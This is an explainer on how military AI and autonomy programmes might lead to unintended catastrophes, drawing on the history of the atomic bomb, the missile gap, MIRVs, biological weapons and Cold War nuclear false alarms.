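# How military robotics and AI programmes could lead to catastrophes that no one intended

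## The concern and the ideas it rests on

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics to find targets, steer vehicles, shoot down incoming missiles and, increasingly, attack people and equipment. Several governments run large programmes to extend that use. Critics, including some inside the armed forces, worry that these programmes could lead to a disaster that no government, company or commander wanted. It might be an attack on civilians after a software error, a war that escalated because two automated forces reacted to each other or, in the worst case, a catastrophe for much of humanity.

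This is a different worry from the fear of a dictator with robot soldiers. Everyone involved may be competent and may sincerely believe that they are acting in self-defence. The argument is about a sequence of events, and it has five claims:

1. States start military AI programmes for reasons that seem good to them.
2. The programmes become hard to stop, even when the reasons weaken.
3. Competition and the speed of combat move decisions from people to machines.
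4. The machines fail, or interact with an opponent's machines, in ways no one chose.
5. The harm spreads beyond the incident in which it began.

Researchers can test each claim separately. A historian who knows no machine learning can study whether weapons programmes continue after the reasons for them have gone, and an engineer with no view on arms races can measure how often a target classifier fails. The full sequence can be no more likely than its least likely claim, and is usually less likely. If each of the five claims has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. Some of the harms could still occur if one claim were false. A faulty weapon can kill a bus full of civilians whether or not anyone could have cancelled the programme that built it.

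### Autonomy and human control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition in its directive on autonomy in weapons. The Phalanx gun, which has defended warships for more than four decades, fits this definition because its radar tracks an incoming missile and the gun fires according to criteria the crew set beforehand. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions while a person makes the formal decision. A typical example is a program that scans hours of drone video, marks what it classifies as military vehicles and passes the list to an analyst.

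In an explainer on the weapons talks in Geneva, the Turkish broadcaster A News distinguishes autonomous weapons from drones and from weapons that use AI, since they are often confused. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote operator picks the target and fires, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. The important difference is how much the operator knows, because the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where.

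Governments and scholars define "autonomous weapon" differently. France reserves the term for a weapon that can change its own rules of operation, which would exclude the Phalanx and nearly everything else in service. Some scholars include any weapon that can release lethal force without a person's confirmation, and under the broadest definitions even a land mine qualifies. Because definitions vary this much, one person can correctly say that autonomous weapons do not exist yet while another correctly says that they have existed for decades.

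Human Rights Watch set out a second group of terms in a 2012 report to describe where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target.

| Position | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each attack | The crew of a remotely piloted drone, who release each missile themselves |
| On the loop | Watches and can veto | An officer supervising a ship's defensive gun in automatic mode |
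| Out of the loop | Has no part after activation | A loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead, that circles until it detects a radar transmitter and dives on it |

The ship's gun and the loitering munition are both autonomous weapons, since neither waits for approval. Decision-support software leaves the decision to a person, at least formally, but that person's ability to catch mistakes depends on time and information. A missile at twice the speed of sound covers ten kilometres in about 15 seconds, and an officer with a veto has to notice a mistake, understand it and act within that time. An analyst with a long list of recommended targets and a short deadline may accept them without checking, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. Decisions can therefore move from people to machines without anyone ordering the change.

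### Why programmes begin

States usually arm because they fear each other. One state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other's response leaves both worse off. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. For example, if a state buys armed drones to guard its border, its neighbour can see the drones but not the intention behind them, and the drones could also cross the border. The neighbour buys more drones in response, and the first state takes this as evidence of the hostility it had feared.

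The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of weapon look alike. Autonomy seems hard to detect. An observer can count an opponent's drones but cannot tell from outside whether a person must approve each shot, and a software update could change that overnight.

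*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an edge by "operating at machine speed". This restraint is reasonable, but if officials in two rival countries hold the same view, suspicion that the other has adopted such weapons could be enough for either to do the same.

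The dilemma is not inevitable. Some states do plan aggression, and their neighbours' fear is then justified. Other states find ways out of it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the two superpowers limited their missile defences, as a case of rivals managing a technology together.

### Why programmes continue

Fear of a rival helps explain why a programme starts, but it is a weaker explanation for why the programme continues after the rival has gone. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, carried on after Germany's defeat. The most useful idea for explaining this persistence is technological momentum, a term used by Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied the growth of electric power between 1880 and 1930. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) describes how momentum builds. Engineers acquire specialised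 knowledge, firms build factories for the particular machines, and investors come to depend on the system's success. Government agencies, universities and professional societies then grow around the same technology, and each of these groups loses something if the system changes course.

Hughes rejected the idea that any of this is inevitable, and his favourite counter-example was London. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) recounts that in the early twentieth century Chicago had a single consolidated electricity supply, while greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies. British engineers were capable of building something better, but Parliament had protected the authority of local governments, which could not regulate a network that crossed their boundaries. For decades, politics held back a technology with a strong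 technical case, and Londoners paid high electricity costs as a result.

Large systems also decline. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, count American electric streetcars and British coal among their cases, and they call the forces that resist change neither inevitable nor fully deterministic. Scholars disagree about what it takes to change the course of such systems. Hughes thought that only an upheaval on the scale of a war would divert a system with real momentum. Richard Hirsh, whose work Sovacool and colleagues cite against him, found that social and regulatory movements could do it when technical change helped them. The disagreement matters for weapons because war may break the momentum of a civilian industry but is more likely to add to that of an arms programme. If Hughes is right, arms programmes therefore probably lack the main check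 on civilian systems.

Hughes also saw how a programme can create reasons for its own work. He drew on Donald MacKenzie's research into missile guidance. MacKenzie found that the engineer Charles Stark Draper's laboratory pursued maximum accuracy partly because its staff were good at improving it, while other laboratories put reliability and cost first. Greater accuracy then changed what strategists wanted missiles to do.

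Momentum can also slow the adoption of new weapons. In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview from the mid-1980s, Hughes mentioned Henry Kissinger's complaint that American military chiefs were slow to take up new technology. He thought it naive, because armed forces are tied to their existing equipment and habits. An air force that has built its careers around pilots, for example, has reasons to resist drones. On this view, momentum delays autonomous weapons at first but protects them once there are factories and officers devoted to them.

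Belief in inevitability may have some of the same effect. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. An official who thinks autonomous weapons are coming whatever anyone does has little reason to try to limit them.

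### The problem of timing

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard explanation of why it is hard to stop a dangerous programme early. Early in its life a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify the change. Once the effects are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). A legislator who wants to cancel a military AI project in its first year has no accident to point to. Ten years later there may have been an accident, but there will also be trained units, contracts and an opponent with similar weapons. Economists use the term lock-in for a situation where giving up a technology costs much more than keeping it.

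Collingridge looked for long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs that a technology would be hard to correct. Small armed drones look easy to correct by all of these measures, because they are cheap, manufacturers can redesign them in months, and much of what makes them autonomous is software. But Collingridge also warned that competition, including between states, narrows the options, because rivals put their effort into improving one approach and stop looking at others. A government with no rivals could scrap its autonomous drones fairly cheaply, but one with an armed rival would give that rival an advantage. That is the main drawback of stopping, and no feature of the hardware reduces it.

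Genus and Stirling report that critics think the dilemma separates early stages of a project from late ones, and technology from society, more sharply than happens in practice. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces the dilemma to three assumptions, about time, knowledge and the power of the people involved, and notes that Collingridge himself criticised it. Much of his work was on ways around it, such as keeping alternatives open and preferring technologies that tolerate mistakes. The dilemma is therefore a reason to build weapons that a government can modify or withdraw, rather than to do nothing.

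### How harm arises without intent

Accidents, inadvertent escalation and deliberate misuse can look the same in news reports. In an accident, a system behaves in a way its operators did not intend. An unintended engagement occurs when a weapon attacks a person or object that its operators did not mean to attack. Inadvertent escalation can happen without a malfunction, as when one side deliberately jams a radar that it takes for part of the enemy's ordinary air defence, unaware that the enemy also uses it to watch for nuclear attack and regards any interference as the start of one. Deliberate misuse, such as a commander ordering a drone attack on a village, may be the most common of the three, but it falls outside this concern because someone intended the harm.

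Arnold and Toner (2021) argued in *AI Accidents* that accidents should be expected because machine learning is powerful but fragile. Even the most advanced tools, they said, can fail unpredictably and cripple the larger systems that depend on them, including weapons platforms. They were writing about the technology of 2021, so their argument does not show how often a weapon in service today will fail.

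Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that analysts relied too heavily on dividing risks into accidents and misuse, which both focus attention on the last step before the harm, the careless engineer or the malicious user. They proposed a third category, structure, for risks that come from the incentives and the situation a technology creates. A risk is structural if it would remain about the same even if one person behaved better. They compared it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set off the slide. One of their examples was the European railway system of 1914, which ran as its designers intended, but whose interlocking timetables pushed governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Historians still dispute how much the timetables contributed to the war, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged.

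AI can change the situation that states face. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, and better data processing might let one state track the other's missile submarines. A government that fears losing its deterrent has a motive to escalate early in a crisis, even if no autonomous weapons are involved. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. Conversely, pressure on an organisation can cause what looks like a technical failure. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough to brake. Its engineers, whose unit's future was in doubt, had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Domestic regulators can counter such pressure,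 but no comparable authority oversees rival armies.

The categories overlap. The forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (x-risk is short for existential risk) prompted a long argument about negligence, because "accident" seems to excuse people who build something reckless that goes wrong. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the word doesn't excuse anyone when the product has been deployed, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He saw more of that problem in "structural", which suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The structural label can also be applied to almost any disaster, because there is almost always some incentive behind it. The label is useful only where someone can say which incentive mattered and what would have happened without it.

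### Three scales of harm

A single strike can kill one person or several hundred, and the 2026 strike on Minab in Iran shows how serious a single strike can be. A war can kill thousands or millions. A global catastrophe here means harm to a large share of humanity. A tenth of the world's population is now more than 800 million people, roughly ten times the death toll of the Second World War.

There is less evidence about the larger scales of harm. Investigators can examine a strike, count the dead and sometimes recover the data that the operators saw. For an unintended war between automated forces, analysts rely on near misses, war games and reasoning from older conflicts. No one has observed a global catastrophe of this kind. Evidence about bad strikes also cannot simply be scaled up to wars, because different people make the decisions. After a strike, political leaders can still apologise,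 hold fire or call the other side, and most deadly incidents between armed states have ended short of war. A war would become a global catastrophe only if it also involved nuclear or biological weapons, or AI systems that the people responsible could no longer limit or stop. Anyone who argues that this could happen has to say which of these would be involved and why nobody would intervene.

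## Weapons programmes that continued after their reasons had gone, 1939 to 1975

The claim that weapons programmes become hard to stop is older than military AI and can be tested against past programmes. In the four cases below, governments began or enlarged a weapons programme because they feared a rival, and that fear later proved wrong or weakened considerably. In three cases, the American programme continued anyway. In the fourth, biological weapons, the United States stopped its programme while the Soviet Union expanded its own.

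### The atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, eight months earlier. Many of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb were refugees from the Nazis. As late as June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists knew whatever the Americans knew.

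German officials had by then decided against a full bomb programme. According to *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), a review of their uranium research concluded that no bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. The army handed the work to a civilian research council, where it continued with the support of the armaments minister, Albert Speer. The Max Planck Society, in *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, dates the end of the bomb idea to a June 1942 meeting where the physicist Werner Heisenberg told a military delegation of his doubts. Historians disagree about what to call the remaining work. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, insists that it was a nuclear weapons programme and that the scientists knew what they were doing, while others describe it as reactor research. Germany never built the huge factories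 that a bomb required.

The Allies learned gradually that Germany was not close to having an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat that conclusion as final while any evidence pointed the other way. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured German laboratories, reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Manhattan Project tested its first bomb in July, and American aircraft dropped two bombs on Japan in August.

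Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to resign over the change of purpose. In a passage reproduced in Miller (2005), *Leaving Manhatten Project*, he explained that he had joined because he wanted a bomb solely to deter a German one, and that he never meant anyone to use it, even on Germany. He told the rest of the story in a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project", excerpted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Rotblat Account*. He left on Christmas Eve 1944, once he knew that the Germans had given up on building a bomb.

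He also recorded why others who had feared a German bomb stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these people were a minority, and that most of his colleagues were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. He was one witness, writing four decades later. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he too had kept working through his doubts, because the Germans might still find a shortcut.

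The Manhattan Project had also acquired new purposes, so its leaders always had a reason to continue, even after the original one had gone. Groves said over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets, which shocked Rotblat because the Soviet Union was then an ally. War planners, meanwhile, turned to Japan.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

After 1945 the Soviet Union became the feared rival. Between 1954 and 1957 American intelligence analysts predicted that it would soon have hundreds of long-range bombers. In 1956 it had about 30 of its new M-4 bombers. It built only 93 in all, and they lacked the range for their mission. Photographs from U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, undermined the predictions. The American bomber fleet still grew to more than 2,500.

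The missile gap followed the same course. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The CIA (1975) traced the controversy to an estimate that analysts drafted in response, judging that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority. By the summer of 1958 the most alarming forecasts were that the Soviet Union would have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, feared that such a force could destroy American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

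The evidence for all this was thin. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of 1960 judged that series production had probably begun, but it could not positively identify a single operational launch site. In June 1961 analysts still could not confirm one outside the test range, although CIA (1961) inferred that at least two to four existed. The official figure was then 50 to 100 launchers. By September, according to a memorandum later published by the State Department, analysts believed this was probably too high. Later that month, after new intelligence on launch sites, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) cut the figure to between 10 and 25.

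Popular accounts often give a more dramatic figure. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, remembered learning in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs against about forty American ones. The September estimate gives the wider range, but a late 1963 estimate in the State Department records supports him in part. According to that estimate, the Soviet Union had deployed its first-generation missile on only four launchers, all at one site. The United States did not slow down after the correction and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, although *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study from the 1980s, credits the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, with resisting the armed forces' demands for still more.

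Some writers on AI risk draw a general warning from the atomic and missile cases. They argue that well-informed people believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy that had already decided against a crash programme, and that the main effect of their effort was to produce dangerous weapons sooner, by perhaps a decade for the bomb and about five years for large missile forces. These writers advise making sure a rival is really racing before starting a crash programme.

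The advice is sound, but the history supports it less well than the argument suggests. The figures of a decade and five years are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable until 1942, and underestimating a rival can be a mistake too. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in August 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. The missile race was also real, although the Americans had badly misjudged its pace. The September 1961 estimate judged that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs while developing a smaller one. By October 1963 the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 operational launchers. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) found no sign that Moscow was trying to match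 American numbers, but it also judged that Moscow would not accept inferiority.

### Missiles with several warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. The best-known public reason for building them was to overcome Soviet missile defence, since extra warheads can exhaust a fixed number of interceptors. The concern had some basis. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–3–61* (1961) described an extensive Soviet anti-missile programme, though analysts could not judge when it would produce a working system or how good that system would be. The Soviet Union later built defences around Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited such defences, but the United States kept its MIRVs.

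MIRVs were originally a response to a shortage of missiles, not to missile defence. *The Origin of MIRV*, which draws on Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975), quotes Pentagon testimony from 1968 that planners in 1961 and 1962 had found more targets than they had Minuteman missiles. Splitting each missile's payload would let them cover the extra targets. Melvin Laird, then defence secretary, told senators in 1969 that funding had begun before anyone knew of the Moscow defences. McNamara liked MIRVs partly because he could add warheads while refusing the generals more missiles.

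The United States deployed its first MIRVs on land in 1970 and at sea in 1971. *Busload of Megatons*, in *Time*, reported plans to fit them to 500 Minuteman missiles and to 496 of the 656 missiles on submarines. According to the physicist Richard Garwin, officials did not seriously consider giving them up when the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty removed the threat from missile defences. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* recounts that in March 1974 a senator asked the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, why the country needed MIRVs if the Soviet Union had no missile defences. "We do not," Schlesinger replied. He added that research on them was a precaution in case Moscow broke the treaty, but by then MIRVs had been in service for almost four years.

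MIRVs seriously weakened nuclear stability. *The Origin of MIRV* cites a calculation that one accurate 50-kiloton warhead would have about a 62 per cent chance of destroying a moderately hardened silo. If warheads succeed or fail independently, three would have a 1 − 0.38³, or about 95 per cent, chance of destroying it. An attacker with ten such warheads on each missile could aim three at each of 1,000 silos using only 300 missiles, and expect to destroy about 945. The same attack would take 3,000 single-warhead missiles. A real attack would destroy fewer silos, partly because the first explosions can destroy warheads arriving behind them, but MIRVs still increase the advantage of striking first. The Soviet Union deployed MIRVs from the mid-1970s. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes how these made Americans feel vulnerable in turn and contributed to the large American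 build-up that followed.

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed research at the Pentagon, thought that nobody could have prevented MIRVs. He found several independent lines of work leading towards them, including a rocket stage for launching multiple satellites, and argued that developers would have found a way round any barrier. *The Origin of MIRV* rejects this argument. The Soviet Union had used comparable technology on its early Venus probes but did not build MIRVs at the time. Developing a device and deploying it are separate decisions, and American officials wanted these warheads for explicit military purposes.

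In *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), Krepon also doubts that technology or vested interests explain the scale of deployment. He gives more weight to counterforce, the doctrine of aiming at an enemy's weapons, and to the Soviet missile force, which was growing by 200 to 300 missiles a year. If he is right, the treaty removed only one of several reasons for MIRV, and the programme is a weaker example of momentum than its deployment after 1972 suggests. The reasons its supporters gave did change with the audience, however. Potter (1977) lists four used at different times: covering targets, penetrating defences, winning a domestic argument against American missile defence and bargaining with Moscow.

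### Biological weapons

The United States began its biological weapons programme during the Second World War, when officials feared germ attacks by Germany and Japan. Japan did use such weapons in China, but Germany had almost no offensive programme. After the war, the United States continued the programme because of the Soviet Union. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. His advisers doubted their military value because germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and because the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Germ weapons are also fairly cheap, so American research risked showing poorer states how to make them.

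The United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons and in 1972 signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. The Soviet Union also signed, then enlarged its secret programme. Soviet officials believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed that they would cheat. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, is the main history of the programme and describes a network of institutes working behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax accidentally leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

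Nuclear weapons cannot explain why the United States ended its biological weapons programme and the Soviet Union did not, because both countries had them. Nixon's officials could review the American programme from outside, and it had relatively few supporters. Outside scientists, notably the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, argued openly against it. The government also turned part of the main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, into a cancer research centre. In the Soviet Union, leading biologists saw military money as a way to rebuild a field that Stalin's government had crippled, and there was no free press or independent parliament to question them. Two countries are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but they do show that one rival can stop without the other following, especially when neither can inspect the other's laboratories.

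### How the programmes kept going

Money already spent can sustain a programme both by reducing the cost of finishing it and by making it politically harder to stop. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years of work and $1.8 billion in the next three. At its peak the project employed about one American in a thousand. No government would have begun such a project in May 1945 to defeat Japan, but with the factories running, the remaining cost was small compared with what the bomb might achieve. An official who ignored past spending could therefore still have chosen to continue. The political motive had little to do with the bomb's usefulness. In March 1945 James Byrnes, one of Roosevelt's senior officials, warned him that Congress would investigate relentlessly if two billion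 dollars produced nothing.

Organisations with a stake in a weapon can also influence the evidence about it. In September 1961, the head of Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had about 50 missile launchers, while the rest of the intelligence community estimated 10 to 25. He forecast about 250 by mid-1963, while the majority forecast 75 to 125, which proved much closer. He argued partly that the aggressiveness of Soviet foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force. The Air Force would own most of the missiles that the United States built in response, although this does not prove that its analysts were insincere. The MIRV case is more mixed. An Air Force contractor proposed MIRVs for the Navy's new missile in 1964, but the heads of the armed services had preferred one large warhead until civilian officials persuaded them otherwise.

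Secrecy kept people who might have objected from talking to each other. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so Rotblat said he was worried about his wife in Poland. The corrected missile estimate of 1961 was so highly classified that many people who had worked on the supposed gap could not see it. Secrecy also makes the worst case difficult to disprove. Groves could suppose that Germany had hidden a bomb project, and Soviet officials could suppose that the Americans had hidden a germ programme. They knew from their own secret programmes that this was possible.

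The clearest evidence of doctrine growing around a weapon comes from MIRV. Planners wanted more warheads because they had more targets than missiles. Once they had thousands more warheads, they drew up much longer target lists, which made the warheads harder to give up. The best evidence of technical fascination comes from Los Alamos, where Rotblat's colleagues admitted they were curious. Something similar appears in a 1967 interview in which McNamara defended MIRV partly by saying that the United States was capitalising on a major technological advance. Doctrine can grow around a weapon, and technical fascination can take hold, without anyone being dishonest or wanting a war.

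### Programmes that stopped

These cases are famous largely because the programmes continued and produced weapons. A programme that a government quietly closes leaves no arsenal and few memoirs, so a list of well-known cases exaggerates how often programmes continue after their reasons have gone. An accurate estimate would also have to count the programmes that ended.

Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) identified nearly twenty states that had begun moving towards nuclear weapons and then reversed course. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so on these figures roughly two in three of the states that started turned back. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt's *The Little-Known Story of Deproliferation* (2010) also found that more states had abandoned nuclear weapons work than had continued it. Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan are among those that turned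 back.

The counts depend on what qualifies as a programme. Levite included states that slowed their work as well as those that ended it, and many of the states on such lists had done little more than research. Far fewer have given up a weapon they had already built. South Africa is the only state to have made its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. It had six bombs when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction at the end of the 1980s, and he revealed their existence only in 1993. When he gave the order, Cuban troops were withdrawing from Angola, the Cold War was winding down and the government wanted to end its isolation. It may also have wanted to avoid leaving the bombs to a government led by the African National Congress. Secrecy made the programme easier to stop. It was small, and few people outside it knew that it existed, so it had no public constituency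 to defend it.

American governments have also cancelled advanced weapons, including several armed robots in later decades. *The Origin of MIRV* notes that by the early 1960s the United States had cancelled all its long-range strategic cruise missile projects. Some cancellations were later reversed, as when President Ronald Reagan revived the B-1 bomber that his predecessor, Jimmy Carter, had stopped. Garwin recalled that the Air Force had repeatedly cancelled a new air-launched cruise missile because it threatened the B-1 programme. As Hughes had suggested, an organisation's attachment to one weapon can thus keep another from being built.

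The counts and the four cases suggest that governments often stop weapons programmes at the research stage, but seldom once they have built the weapons and face a rival with similar ones. This is a narrower claim than critics often make, and it is what Collingridge's account of timing would predict.

Even a mature weapons programme needs continued work to preserve its skills. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nuclear weapons designers for their 1995 article *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They concluded that much of the skill involved is tacit, which means designers learn it through practice and from each other and cannot fully write it down. If design work stopped and the last designers retired without successors, a state that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent part of it. The United States had a similar problem in the 2000s,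 when it needed to refurbish an old warhead and found that it no longer knew how to make one of the materials inside.

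## Automated warning systems and the first military AI programme, 1960 to 1993

By the 1960s a missile could fly from the Soviet Union to the United States in about half an hour. Both governments built networks of radars, satellites and computers to detect an attack early enough for commanders to respond. These networks were decision-support systems, meaning that people still decided what to do. They produced many false alarms, and unusually detailed records of the American ones show how people behave when a screen wrongly shows that a nuclear war has begun.

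In October 1960 a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an introduction to a set of declassified documents, recounts that the echoes led to a report of a missile attack, which officers soon recognised as false. From 1972 the United States linked its sensors through the computers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), an American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, so an error could then start in the computers as well as the sensors.

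NORAD sent its warnings to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. As an important safeguard, the system combined satellites, which detected the heat of rocket engines, with ground radars, which then tracked the missiles themselves. Something that caused a false reading in one kind of sensor was therefore unlikely to cause one in the other.

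### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. According to an explanation by Defense Secretary Harold Brown, which White House military aide William Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong. Some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD, and the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected nothing. The officers judged the alarm false in under six minutes, although Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts it at eight. By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not on board.

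The false alarm occurred while engineers were testing NORAD's new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. The National Security Archive calls the usual story, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the government built a separate test centre after the alarm, for $16 million.

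A different fault caused the alarm of 3 June 1980, which Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate. At about 2.26 a.m., the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty officer ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's screens also began to show an attack.

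Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The chronology in *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, shows that about half an hour still passed between the first large numbers and the end of the last conference.

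Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent out messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending. On 6 June, when they ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault, the false warning reappeared and the bomber crews started their engines again.

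The June 1980 alarm may also explain a well-known story. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then reported 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates placed this in November 1979, but that alarm came in mid-morning in Washington. June 1980 better fits both the hour and the figure of 2,200, which contains only twos and zeros.

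The best-known Soviet false alarm was harder to dismiss because the error was in the satellite system itself. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Relations with the West were tense, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. The satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled that there was no rule about how long he could think, but that every second of delay took time from the country's leaders.

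Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm within minutes. His main reason, according to Physics Today, was that a real American attack would have used far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar had not confirmed a launch, though this was weak evidence at first because radar could see missiles only well after they had taken off. *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) shows how unsure he was. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

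Petrov's decision was good, but it probably did not prevent a nuclear war by itself. He had no power to launch anything, and Soviet forces were probably not prepared to fire on a satellite warning alone. Chatham House suggests a more limited danger, that his superiors might have issued a preliminary command to ready the chain of command for a launch order.

American officials also disagreed about how dangerous their own alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the bad data correctly. GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Starting a bomber's engines is far short of sending it to attack, but Soviet officers might have seen the American alert and ordered one of their own. When journalists asked a Pentagon official about such a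 chain reaction, he could only say he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

Some alarms left much less time to respond. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the west coast indicated that a submarine had fired a missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had actually detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

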